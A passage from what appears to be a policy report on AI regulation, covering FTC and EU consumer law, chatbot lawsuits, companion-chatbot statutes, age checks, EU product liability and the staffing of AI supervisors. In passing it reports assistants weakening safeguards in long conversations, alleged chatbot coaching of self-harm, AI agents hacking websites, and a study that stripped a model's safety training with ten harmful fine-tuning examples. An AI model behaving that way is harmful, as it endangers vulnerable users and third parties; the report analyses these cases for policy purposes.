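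"Safe for teens" is clearly material, because the FTC presumes that express claims are, and this one concerns safety. Since the advertisement targets a particular group, the agency would consider how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. Company A could argue that the claim doesn't mislead because nobody takes "safe" to mean perfect, and the FTC generally ignores boasts that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. But a parent could reasonably assume that the company had tested the conversations parents worry about and found them safe. The claim is hard to defend because the assistant in the earlier example gave a dangerous answer in 4% of very long conversations about self-harm, compared with 0.5% of short ones. A warning in the terms of use might not help, since fine print often doesn't correct a misleading headline.

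A Texas court has already accepted a similar argument. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (September 15, 2026)* (2026) reports that the state won partial summary judgment against a social media platform whose "Restricted Mode" often failed to filter content unsuitable for minors.

Company A's silence about long conversations could also be deceptive, because leaving out a fact is deceptive if including it would have kept a claim from misleading. The second test, unfairness, doesn't depend on any claim. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. In its 1980 statement on unfairness, the FTC counts health and safety risks as injury and cites a 1973 case about free razor blades that small children could get hold of.

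Teenagers can't reasonably avoid a weakness that only Company A knows about. To weigh the benefits, suppose the company has as many teenage users in the United States as in the EU, so that 1,200 very long conversations a month produce a dangerous answer. Suppose also that rechecking each conversation every 20 messages would cut the failure rate from 4% to 0.5% and cost $3 million a year. That would prevent about 12,600 dangerous conversations a year at roughly $240 each. Company A would struggle to show that leaving the weakness alone benefited anyone more than fixing it would.

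Emotional harm is a harder case because, under the 1980 statement, it doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair, though it may in extreme cases with tangible injury. That exception would cover a teenager who injures herself on the assistant's advice, but probably not one who gives up her friends for it. This caution followed a 1978 FTC proposal to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, which led Congress to cut back the agency's powers. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the agency's AI work to that episode. The comparison is only partly fair, because parents could check how much sugar a cereal contained but can't check how an assistant behaves after a hundred messages.

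The cancellation case is the easiest to prove. A 2010 law on online subscriptions requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop recurring charges. If Company A's obstacles make 200,000 subscribers pay for one extra month at $20, those subscribers lose $4 million in total. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over how it enrolled Prime members and made it hard for them to leave. In August 2026 the bill-payment company Doxo agreed to pay $2.1 million and provide simple cancellation, according to National Law Review's *FTC Secures $2.1 Million Settlement with Bill Payment Firm Doxo*. An agency with few technical staff may prefer such cases, even though the weak safeguards are far more dangerous.

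### The European test

The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices bans conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort consumers' economic decisions. It also bans misleading claims and omissions, and aggressive practices such as coercion or undue influence. National authorities enforce it.

The claim "safe for teens" would probably be misleading in Europe for the same reasons as in America. The directive also protects people who are especially vulnerable because of their age, if the company could have foreseen the effect on them. It treats disproportionate barriers to ending a contract as a sign of an aggressive practice, so the six screens and phone call Company A requires to cancel would be hard to justify.

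The long conversations are harder to bring under consumer law, because an authority would have to show that the practice affected an economic decision, not just that it caused an injury. Under the European Commission's guidance, deciding to keep using a service counts as such a decision, so the law could cover an assistant that pressed a distressed teenager to stay, but it might not cover one that only gave bad advice.

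### The FTC's cases since 2023

The FTC's first inquiry into a leading AI company became public in July 2023. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023) reports that the agency had sent OpenAI a 20-page letter about privacy, data security and harm to consumers. More than three years later, the FTC had announced no legal action against the company.

The US Federal Trade Commission moved faster against smaller firms that made false claims. In September 2024 it announced "Operation AI Comply", a set of actions against five companies, three of them over deceptive business opportunities, according to Reed Smith. Another of the five, DoNotPay, had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer, and agreed to pay $193,000.

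The fifth company, Rytr, sold a writing tool that could produce customer reviews. In December 2024 the FTC banned it from offering that service, but a year later a new majority reversed the ban. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argues that the complaint never alleged that anyone had published a false review, and that the ban burdened innovation. It also quotes a dissent by Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chairman, who thought the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

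The reversal matters for general-purpose models, which have even more possible uses than Rytr's tool. Under the order, a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception if it provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that the buyer will deceive people. Only the third condition is likely to apply to Company A's model. The company could be liable if its logs showed a customer posting thousands of fake reviews and it kept serving that customer. This gives it some reason not to check too closely how customers use the model, much as Prodigy was worse off for screening posts.

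Cases about false claims have continued. In August 2026, Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over an AI service that supposedly targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by smart devices (FTC, 2026). The FTC alleged that the service relied on resold email lists. The deceived customers were small businesses, so the pharmacy could expect similar protection if Company A exaggerated its model's accuracy.

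The FTC began its work on children in September 2025 by ordering Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm to minors, enforced age limits and made money from users' attention. It issued the orders under a power meant for studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* said that little might change unless the agency then challenged particular conduct.

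The 2026 investigation is more serious. It became public on 30 September, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents hacked websites (Walker 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

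By 4 November the FTC had not taken legal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The agency's request for marketing material suggests one possible case. The hacked websites generally didn't belong to the AI companies' customers, so the FTC may look for a safety claim made to customers that the incidents contradict. Ferguson told Reuters that the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right, the companies would have a harder time blaming the software.

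### State lawsuits

Florida's attorney general was the first state attorney general to sue OpenAI, in June 2026, and in September asked a court to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits, mostly under consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, while OpenAI tells the public the product is safe.

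OpenAI replies that it has built protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders. According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, the company requires users to be at least 13 and those under 18 to have a parent's permission. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that it introduced a set of features called ChatGPT for Teens in August. No court has yet decided whether these measures match what the company told parents.

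Such suits can produce results. In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that covered claims by nearly every state and required stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. But the states are also using consumer law beyond its usual scope. Arkansas wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until more safeguards exist, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. Judges, who can decide whether an advertisement misled parents, are poorly placed to decide when a self-improving model is safe enough to build.

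The bankruptcy of Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, shows a risk of late enforcement, since a large penalty would be of little use against a company that can't pay its existing debts. Several states began investigating the company after a 2024 lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. By October 2026 a coalition of states was asking a bankruptcy court to protect users in any sale of the business, which holds their highly personal conversations. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* counts 40 states in the coalition, while WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) counts 24.

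### European cases

Data protection authorities brought Europe's best-known early cases against chatbots. Italy's authority began investigating OpenAI in March 2023 and fined it €15 million in late 2024. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* lists four alleged violations: failing to report a data breach on time, training on personal data without a valid legal basis, giving users inadequate information and not checking their ages.

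A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without ruling on most of these allegations. Under EU data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy* explains that Italy should have handed the case to Ireland, which had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as that base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. After three years of work, it was still not settled whether OpenAI should have checked children's ages. A company can set an investigation back close to the start by opening a European office while the case is under way.

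Italy also fined the companion app Replika €5 million, partly over its age checks (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). A case under consumer law went more smoothly. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces the rules on unfair practices, investigated whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case in January 2026, after about six months, once DeepSeek had made binding promises to improve its warnings. However, a clearer warning is much easier to provide than a reliable age check.

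### Duties written for chatbots

General consumer law leaves companies to work out what fairness requires. Newer laws are more specific, especially about companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner over many conversations.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2026 | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Covers | AI systems that interact directly with people | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | AI companions that simulate a continuing relationship |
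| Users must learn that it is an AI | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | If a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors | At the start and every three hours |
| Reminder to take a break | No | Every three hours, for known minors | No |
| Self-harm | No specific duty | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | A protocol, including referral to crisis services |
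| Who can enforce it | Public authorities | Injured users can sue | The attorney general |

Under California's SB 243, Company A's assistant could well count as a companion chatbot if it remembers users and chats about their lives, even though the company sells it as a work tool. The pharmacy's assistant wouldn't, because the law excludes chatbots used only for customer service. In the EU, Article 50 would still require that the father be told he is talking to an AI, but it wouldn't ensure that the paracetamol dose is correct.

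SB 243 also requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from users they know are minors, and to report yearly on crisis referrals from July 2027. The number of referrals alone won't show whether they helped anyone. The duties for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, but the law doesn't require it to check, so a company that never asks users their age may have fewer duties than one that does.

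Connecticut's SB 5 also restricts companion services, according to Mills. In October 2025, U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that a year later Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation. The FRONTIER Act would leave state laws protecting minors in place.

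### Whether disclosures and age checks work

Telling people they are dealing with an AI can change what they do. Xueming Luo and colleagues tested this in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019) with sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%.

People can become emotionally attached to a program and confide in it even when they know what it is. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. His secretary had watched him build it, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. This is only an anecdote, but most users of companion AIs are in a similar position. They knowingly chose an AI, so they learn nothing new from a disclosure that they are talking to one.

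The three-hour reminder may also come too late. At one message every 30 seconds, a teenager and an assistant would exchange 100 messages in 50 minutes. In the Company A example, the safeguards would have weakened more than two hours before the first reminder. OpenAI says teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, so most would never see a reminder. A rule based on the number of messages, or on signs of distress, would address the risk better.

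Checking users' ages by asking for a date of birth works badly. The British regulator Ofcom found in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had given an adult age. Estimating age from a face is better but imprecise. The US standards agency NIST tested six programs in 2024, and the best was off by 3.1 years on average on a large set of visa photographs. That is accurate enough to spot most ten-year-olds but not to tell 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

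Stricter checks also push some users elsewhere. David Lang and colleagues studied American state laws that required age checks on pornography sites in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025). They found that searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large site that didn't comply rose by 48% and searches for tools that hide a user's location rose by 24%. The data can't show how many of these people were minors, but they suggest that a rule covering only the best-known assistants would send some teenagers to worse ones.

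Even a good age check inconveniences many adults. Suppose Company A's system recognises 90% of the 3 million minors among its EU users and wrongly flags 5% of the 57 million adults. It would put 2.7 million minors into a safer version, miss 300,000, and ask 2.85 million adults to prove their age or accept the restrictions. That is a reasonable trade if the restrictions are mild and the company deletes the proof of age afterwards. It would be much less reasonable if every flagged adult had to submit a copy of their passport that a hacker might later steal. The 300,000 missed minors are also a reason to make the ordinary version safer in long conversations.

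### Where consumer law falls short

Consumer law covers more businesses than licensing or systemic-risk oversight does. It applies to the pharmacy, and to the small companion app whose 2 million teenage users are too few to put it in the DSA's top tier. It doesn't require a new agency or an agreed measure of a model's capability, so a government could start using it against Company A immediately.

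Authorities usually act only after an injury, but the legal test for deception doesn't require them to wait for one. The FTC could act sooner if it regularly asked companies for the test results behind claims like "safe for teens". It already expects advertisers to have evidence for factual claims when making them.

Bystanders are harder to protect. The razor blade case suggests that unfairness can protect a child who bought nothing, so the FTC could probably count harm to the father's four-year-old. It would be much harder to argue that unfairness covers a town whose water supply fails because a stranger used Company A's model to attack it. The FTC has also been wary of technical safety questions that other bodies understand better. In its 1980 statement, it said it had refused to write a disclosure rule on aerosol propellants because scientific and legislative bodies were already studying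 their safety.

Another objection is that deception law punishes companies for publishing safety commitments. Suppose Company A promises not to release a model that raises novices' success rate at planning an attack by more than 25 percentage points, then releases one that raises it by 30 points. Customers who relied on the promise have grounds for complaint, but a competitor that releases the same model without having made a promise has deceived nobody. Company A's lawyers would therefore advise it to promise less, or to replace the number with words like "appropriate safeguards".

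The objection has some force, but a competitor that makes no promises is less protected than it seems. The FTC treats the sale of a product as an implied claim that it is fit for its purpose, and omissions and unfair practices can be unlawful even without a written promise. Companies also benefit from making credible promises, since a bank may choose Company A because of them. If promises were unenforceable, a careless company could copy Company A's and win the same customers.

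Still, those replies work best when the person harmed is a customer. When the danger is to other people, a competitor could protect itself by promising nothing. Laws such as SB 53 reduce that advantage by making every large developer publish a safety framework, but a framework can be vague. Legislators could require each framework to include measurable limits, so that careful companies aren't the only ones bound by specific commitments. They could also let a company change a limit if it notifies customers and explains why before releasing a model that would exceed the old limit.

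## Dividing responsibility between the platform and the businesses that build on it

Suppose the father asks the pharmacy's assistant how much paracetamol syrup to give his four-year-old. The right dose is 240 milligrams. His bottle contains 250 milligrams in every 5 millilitres, so he should give a little under 5 millilitres, but the assistant tells him to give 10. He gives that amount four times a day for three days, and the child ends up in hospital with liver damage.

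### Who could have prevented the wrong dose

| Who | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | Its latest update scored worse on unit conversion | Fixed the update, or let customers postpone it |
| A cloud company that hosts the model | Which version was running | Told the pharmacy about the change |
| The pharmacy | Parents ask about doses, and it sells two strengths of syrup | Used an ordinary calculator for doses, or passed the question to a pharmacist |
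| The father | What the label says | Compared the answer with the label |

Cloud companies matter because many businesses access AI models through them. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that these businesses may have no contract with the model's developer.

The pharmacy's calculator looks like the most reliable fix, but the pharmacy had little reason to build one if the previous version converted units correctly. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a similar problem in a hospital. One supplier improves its model for scoring surgical risk, and a second supplier's warning system gets worse because it was tuned to the old scores.

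### What Company A must tell the pharmacy

Under *Article 53* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must give businesses that integrate it enough information to have "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations. The minimum list in *Annex XII* includes the model's intended tasks, size, release date and licence, the rules on acceptable use, and the origin of the training data. The list doesn't include error rates, test results or advance notice of an update.

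The pharmacy could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without knowing how often it fails. Adding test results and known failures to the annex, which the Commission can amend as technology develops, would be simpler. The annex could also require, say, 30 days' notice before a provider replaces a model, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

### When the pharmacy becomes a provider itself

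According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a business that modifies a model takes over its provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For Company A's model, that threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $140 million at the chip prices used earlier. The pharmacy could fine-tune the model on its old customer chats for a tiny fraction of that.

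Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if a business doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations. That much compute would cost about $4.6 million. A provider that keeps its training compute secret can leave its customers with a threshold 30 times lower than if it had disclosed the figure.

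A business above the threshold normally has to document only its own changes. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the business takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The guideline spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, but the compute used in a modification is a poor measure of its danger. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the protection from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less. The pharmacy could therefore weaken its model's safeguards by accident, so it should repeat its safety tests after any fine-tuning.

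A business can also become the provider of a high-risk AI system, one that the Act regulates more strictly because of its use. Under the European Commission's *Article 25* text, this happens when someone changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The business doesn't have to alter the model. In one of CERRE's examples, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment tool by writing instructions that make a general-purpose system rank job applicants. CERRE finds the outcome less clear when staff merely use a general assistant to summarise CVs.

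For the pharmacy, the answer depends on medical device law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). An assistant that only repeats the printed leaflet probably isn't a medical device, but one that calculates a dose for a particular child may well be.

As provider of a high-risk system, the pharmacy would gain rights as well as duties. When a business turns another company's system into a high-risk one, the original seller must supply technical documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. But the seller is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in Company A's terms could therefore leave the pharmacy with the legal duties but without the information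 it needs to meet them.

Two other rules limit this problem. Under draft Commission guidelines, a ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service would not count if the seller's marketing promotes those uses, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to have a written agreement on information, and the exception doesn't apply to that requirement. But Schnurr warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk businesses if the duty looks uncertain or excessive.

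None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July, partly because technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The pharmacy must still obey medical device law, which already applies to software.

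### Compensation under the new European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), determines who compensates the child. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that didn't mention software. If Company A replaces the model inside an older assistant, a court may have to decide whether the result is a new product.

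Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December. Less than four months before the deadline, only three had finished, twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, the family generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

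The family has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury. It doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The pharmacy counts as the manufacturer because it sells the assistant under its own name. Company A counts as the manufacturer of a component, and is also liable if a defect in its model made the assistant defective. When both are liable, the family can claim the full amount from either.

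Without help from the court, proof would be the hardest part, since the family can't see the pharmacy's instructions or Company A's test results. Once the claim looks plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. The companies can rebut these presumptions.

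A court also presumes that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered. Because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, people hurt before 2028 cannot use a breach of those rules to trigger this presumption, which would have made their claims easier to prove.

The result depends on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Is the pharmacy liable? | Is Company A liable? |
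|---|---|---|
| Company A's update made the model worse at converting units | Yes | Yes, if the model itself was defective |
| The pharmacy switched off a dose filter supplied with the model | Yes | Probably not |
| The pharmacy fine-tuned the model and made it less accurate | Yes | Possibly, if Company A authorised the change |
| The father ignored a warning to check the label | Yes, if the assistant was still defective | Yes, if a defect in the model was the cause |

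In the update case, Company A can't avoid liability by showing that the model wasn't defective when the pharmacy first bought it, because that defence doesn't cover software updates within the manufacturer's control. Company A could argue that nobody should expect a general-purpose model to calculate doses unchecked, but that argument would be weak if it advertised to pharmacies.

With the filter switched off, Company A can use a defence available to component makers when their customer designed the final product badly. The defence would be harder to establish if Company A had never explained what the filter did.

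The fine-tuning case is less settled. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes its manufacturer, but a modification the original manufacturer authorised counts as within that manufacturer's control. Most fine-tuning of closed models takes place through the provider's own paid service, so Company A might remain responsible for changes the pharmacy made through that service.

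The directive lets a court reduce compensation when the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault. A child isn't responsible for a parent, so on a literal reading the father's mistake counts as a third party's and doesn't reduce the child's compensation. National law may still let the companies recover some of the money from him. If he had taken the overdose himself, the court could have reduced his compensation.

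Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss. The bank's customer who pays a wrong charge because of the same update can't use it. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have helped people bring claims based on fault, including some for discrimination or financial loss. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Those claims still depend on national law.

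### Lawsuits in Canada and the United States

The clearest ruling on whether a business is responsible for what its assistant tells customers comes from a small Canadian case. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Another page of the airline's website gave the actual policy, which didn't allow that. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It also held that he had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that a business would struggle to shift the blame to its assistant.

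American courts have gone further in considering suppliers' liability. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the 2024 suit over a 14-year-old's suicide, also named Google, which had allegedly helped to build the underlying model. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design and allowed a claim against Google as a component manufacturer, because the family alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its model into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. The same theory would be harder to use against Company A, which only gives the pharmacy paid access to its model, unless its engineers helped to build the assistant or the model itself was defective.

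A supplier can also be sued as its customers' agent, as in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says that Workday's software screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a California judge let him sue Workday as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over nationwide to join the age claim, without deciding whether Workday had discriminated. The agency theory suits a specialised vendor better than Company A, which doesn't know what task the pharmacy has given its model.

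*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns the user's share of responsibility. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had given him detailed suicide instructions. According to *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* (Thubron, 2025), the company blamed his "misuse" and said he had broken its terms, which forbid asking for advice on suicide. The weakness in this argument is that OpenAI evidently expected some users to ask for such advice, since it forbade them to.

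In a related case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, who may never have accepted any terms, and then himself after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. Both estates sued OpenAI. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside hers, which a state court had combined with a dozen others, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more suits from October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

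Two Senate bills from 2025 would give courts clearer rules, but like the FRONTIER Act, both will lapse in January unless they pass. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. A business that substantially modified a system, or deliberately misused it, could be liable as if it were the developer. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors make with AI, if the developers published certain information about their models. It probably wouldn't protect Company A here, since the father consulted an assistant, not a pharmacist.

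### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions without waiting for a regulator's order. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* uses related criteria, including who controls a risk and who can foresee it, to allocate duties along the AI supply chain.

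Which party can prevent a fault most cheaply depends on the fault. Suppose Company A could catch the conversion error with a $200,000 test, while each of 400 affected customers could catch it with a $20,000 check. The customers' checks would cost $8 million in total, so Company A should run the test. If the assistant instead gives doses without asking how old the child is, the pharmacy can add the question for almost nothing, while Company A would have to examine 20,000 products to find the omission.

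If only Company A were liable, the pharmacy would have little reason to add the question, and if only the pharmacy were liable, Company A would have little reason to test its update. Making both liable to the family and letting them divide the compensation afterwards is sensible, but it works only if the final division reflects who was at fault, and a contract can prevent that.

Suppose the child's damages are $2 million and a court considers Company A 70% responsible. The pharmacy pays the family and asks Company A for $1.4 million. Their contract limits Company A's liability to one year's fees ($30,000), so the pharmacy bears the other $1.97 million. If the family sues Company A instead, the contract may require the pharmacy to reimburse Company A. The directive stops companies from using such terms against the injured person, but mostly leaves their effect between businesses to national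 law.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends using contracts to settle who bears the compliance risk when a customer modifies a model. That is reasonable between Company A and a large bank, which can negotiate. The pharmacy probably has to accept standard terms. The directive lets a small software supplier agree with its customer that the customer won't pass a claim back to the supplier, but it has no similar protection for a small customer of a large supplier.

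Legislators could fill that gap by voiding any term that makes a small business pay the provider's own share of damages for personal injury. The AI LEAD Act would similarly stop developers from using contracts to unreasonably limit their liability. The pharmacy would still pay in full if it had switched off the filter. Company A might raise its prices, but its $1.4 million share comes to $70 for each of its 20,000 customers. The same bill could bankrupt the pharmacy.

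## Choosing the supervisor, its funding and its penalties

Liability can make Company A pay for a bad update after a child ends up in hospital. To make the company fix the update before that happens, a supervisor needs staff who can find the fault, money to employ them, and a penalty that costs the company more than a delay would.

### Where to put the supervisor

A new agency can have its own mandate and pay scale, but it starts slowly. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. If an AI agency took as long, developers would release several generations of models before it had a confirmed director. The idea remains popular, though. Besides Sanders and Casar's proposed department, Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects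 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

An existing body can begin supervising sooner than a new one. The EU put its AI Office inside the European Commission, which already enforced competition law and the DSA. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, writes that central enforcement also avoids the fragmentation that has slowed data protection cases, which 27 national authorities handle. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so a fine on an American company can become an issue in a tariff dispute.

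The FRONTIER Act would create a similar conflict in the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security without a Senate vote and for no fixed term. The Secretary could also issue or lift an emergency order against the Under Secretary's advice.

Another option is to leave enforcement to sector regulators and give them a central unit of testers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models but can't compel a company to hand one over or fix it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also lacks these powers, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that it has no formal authorisation from Congress. Companies may be more open with testers who can't fine them, but a company that expects bad results can refuse the test. Such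 a unit could have told the medicines authority, the banking supervisor and the transport authority that Company A's update had caused all three complaints, but none of them could have ordered Company A to fix it.

FAI, a Washington think tank, favours using private verifiers because they have expertise and capacity the government lacks. The government would still need enough experts of its own to recognise a bad verifier, or it could repeat the FTC's experience with PwC and Facebook.

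China's Cyberspace Administration writes the rules, reviews services before launch and can order them offline. But it also runs online censorship and answers to the Communist Party's leadership, so a company has little protection if the party turns against it.

For most governments, an existing agency with a separate technical unit seems the best supervisor to start with. It can act within months, and sector regulators can borrow its testers.

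### Staff, budgets and pay

The bodies with the strongest powers don't have the most money:

| Body | Funding | Can it compel a company? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million at the start | No |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million at the start | Yes |
| CAISI | $10 million from Congress for 2026 | No |
| Under Secretary for AI Security (proposed) | None in the bill, apart from registration fees | Yes |

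The European figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and the CAISI figures come from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. That is about four times the safety unit's staff, although other units also do some of this work.

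A rough count suggests that 160 staff isn't excessive. Suppose 30 models carry systemic risk, and each requires two reports a year that take 12 person-weeks apiece to check, plus one test a year that takes 48. At 45 working weeks a year, the reports need 16 people and the tests 32. This would fully occupy the safety unit, leaving no one to investigate incidents. The Digital Omnibus was also set to give the Office sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own model. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that in November 2025 the Office planned to hire another 53 people, partly for this work.

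The American gap is wider. IFP, another Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. IFP assumes that each technical employee earns $195,200, near the top of the ordinary civil service scale, and costs about $350,000 in total. At that rate, the $10 million from Congress would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing power.

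Leading AI companies can pay several times that salary. The UK institute has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, about the same as the American figure, so pay can't be its main advantage. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the institute can work like a start-up because it is free from much of the civil service's bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. Faster hiring and interesting work may therefore attract some experts even when a government can't afford market rates.

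Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, and the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised that much. A separate bill to establish CAISI in law provides only $20 million.

### Charging companies for their own supervision

Under the DSA, the largest services pay for their supervision. The Commission estimates its costs, divides them among the services largely by number of EU users, and caps each provider's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income.

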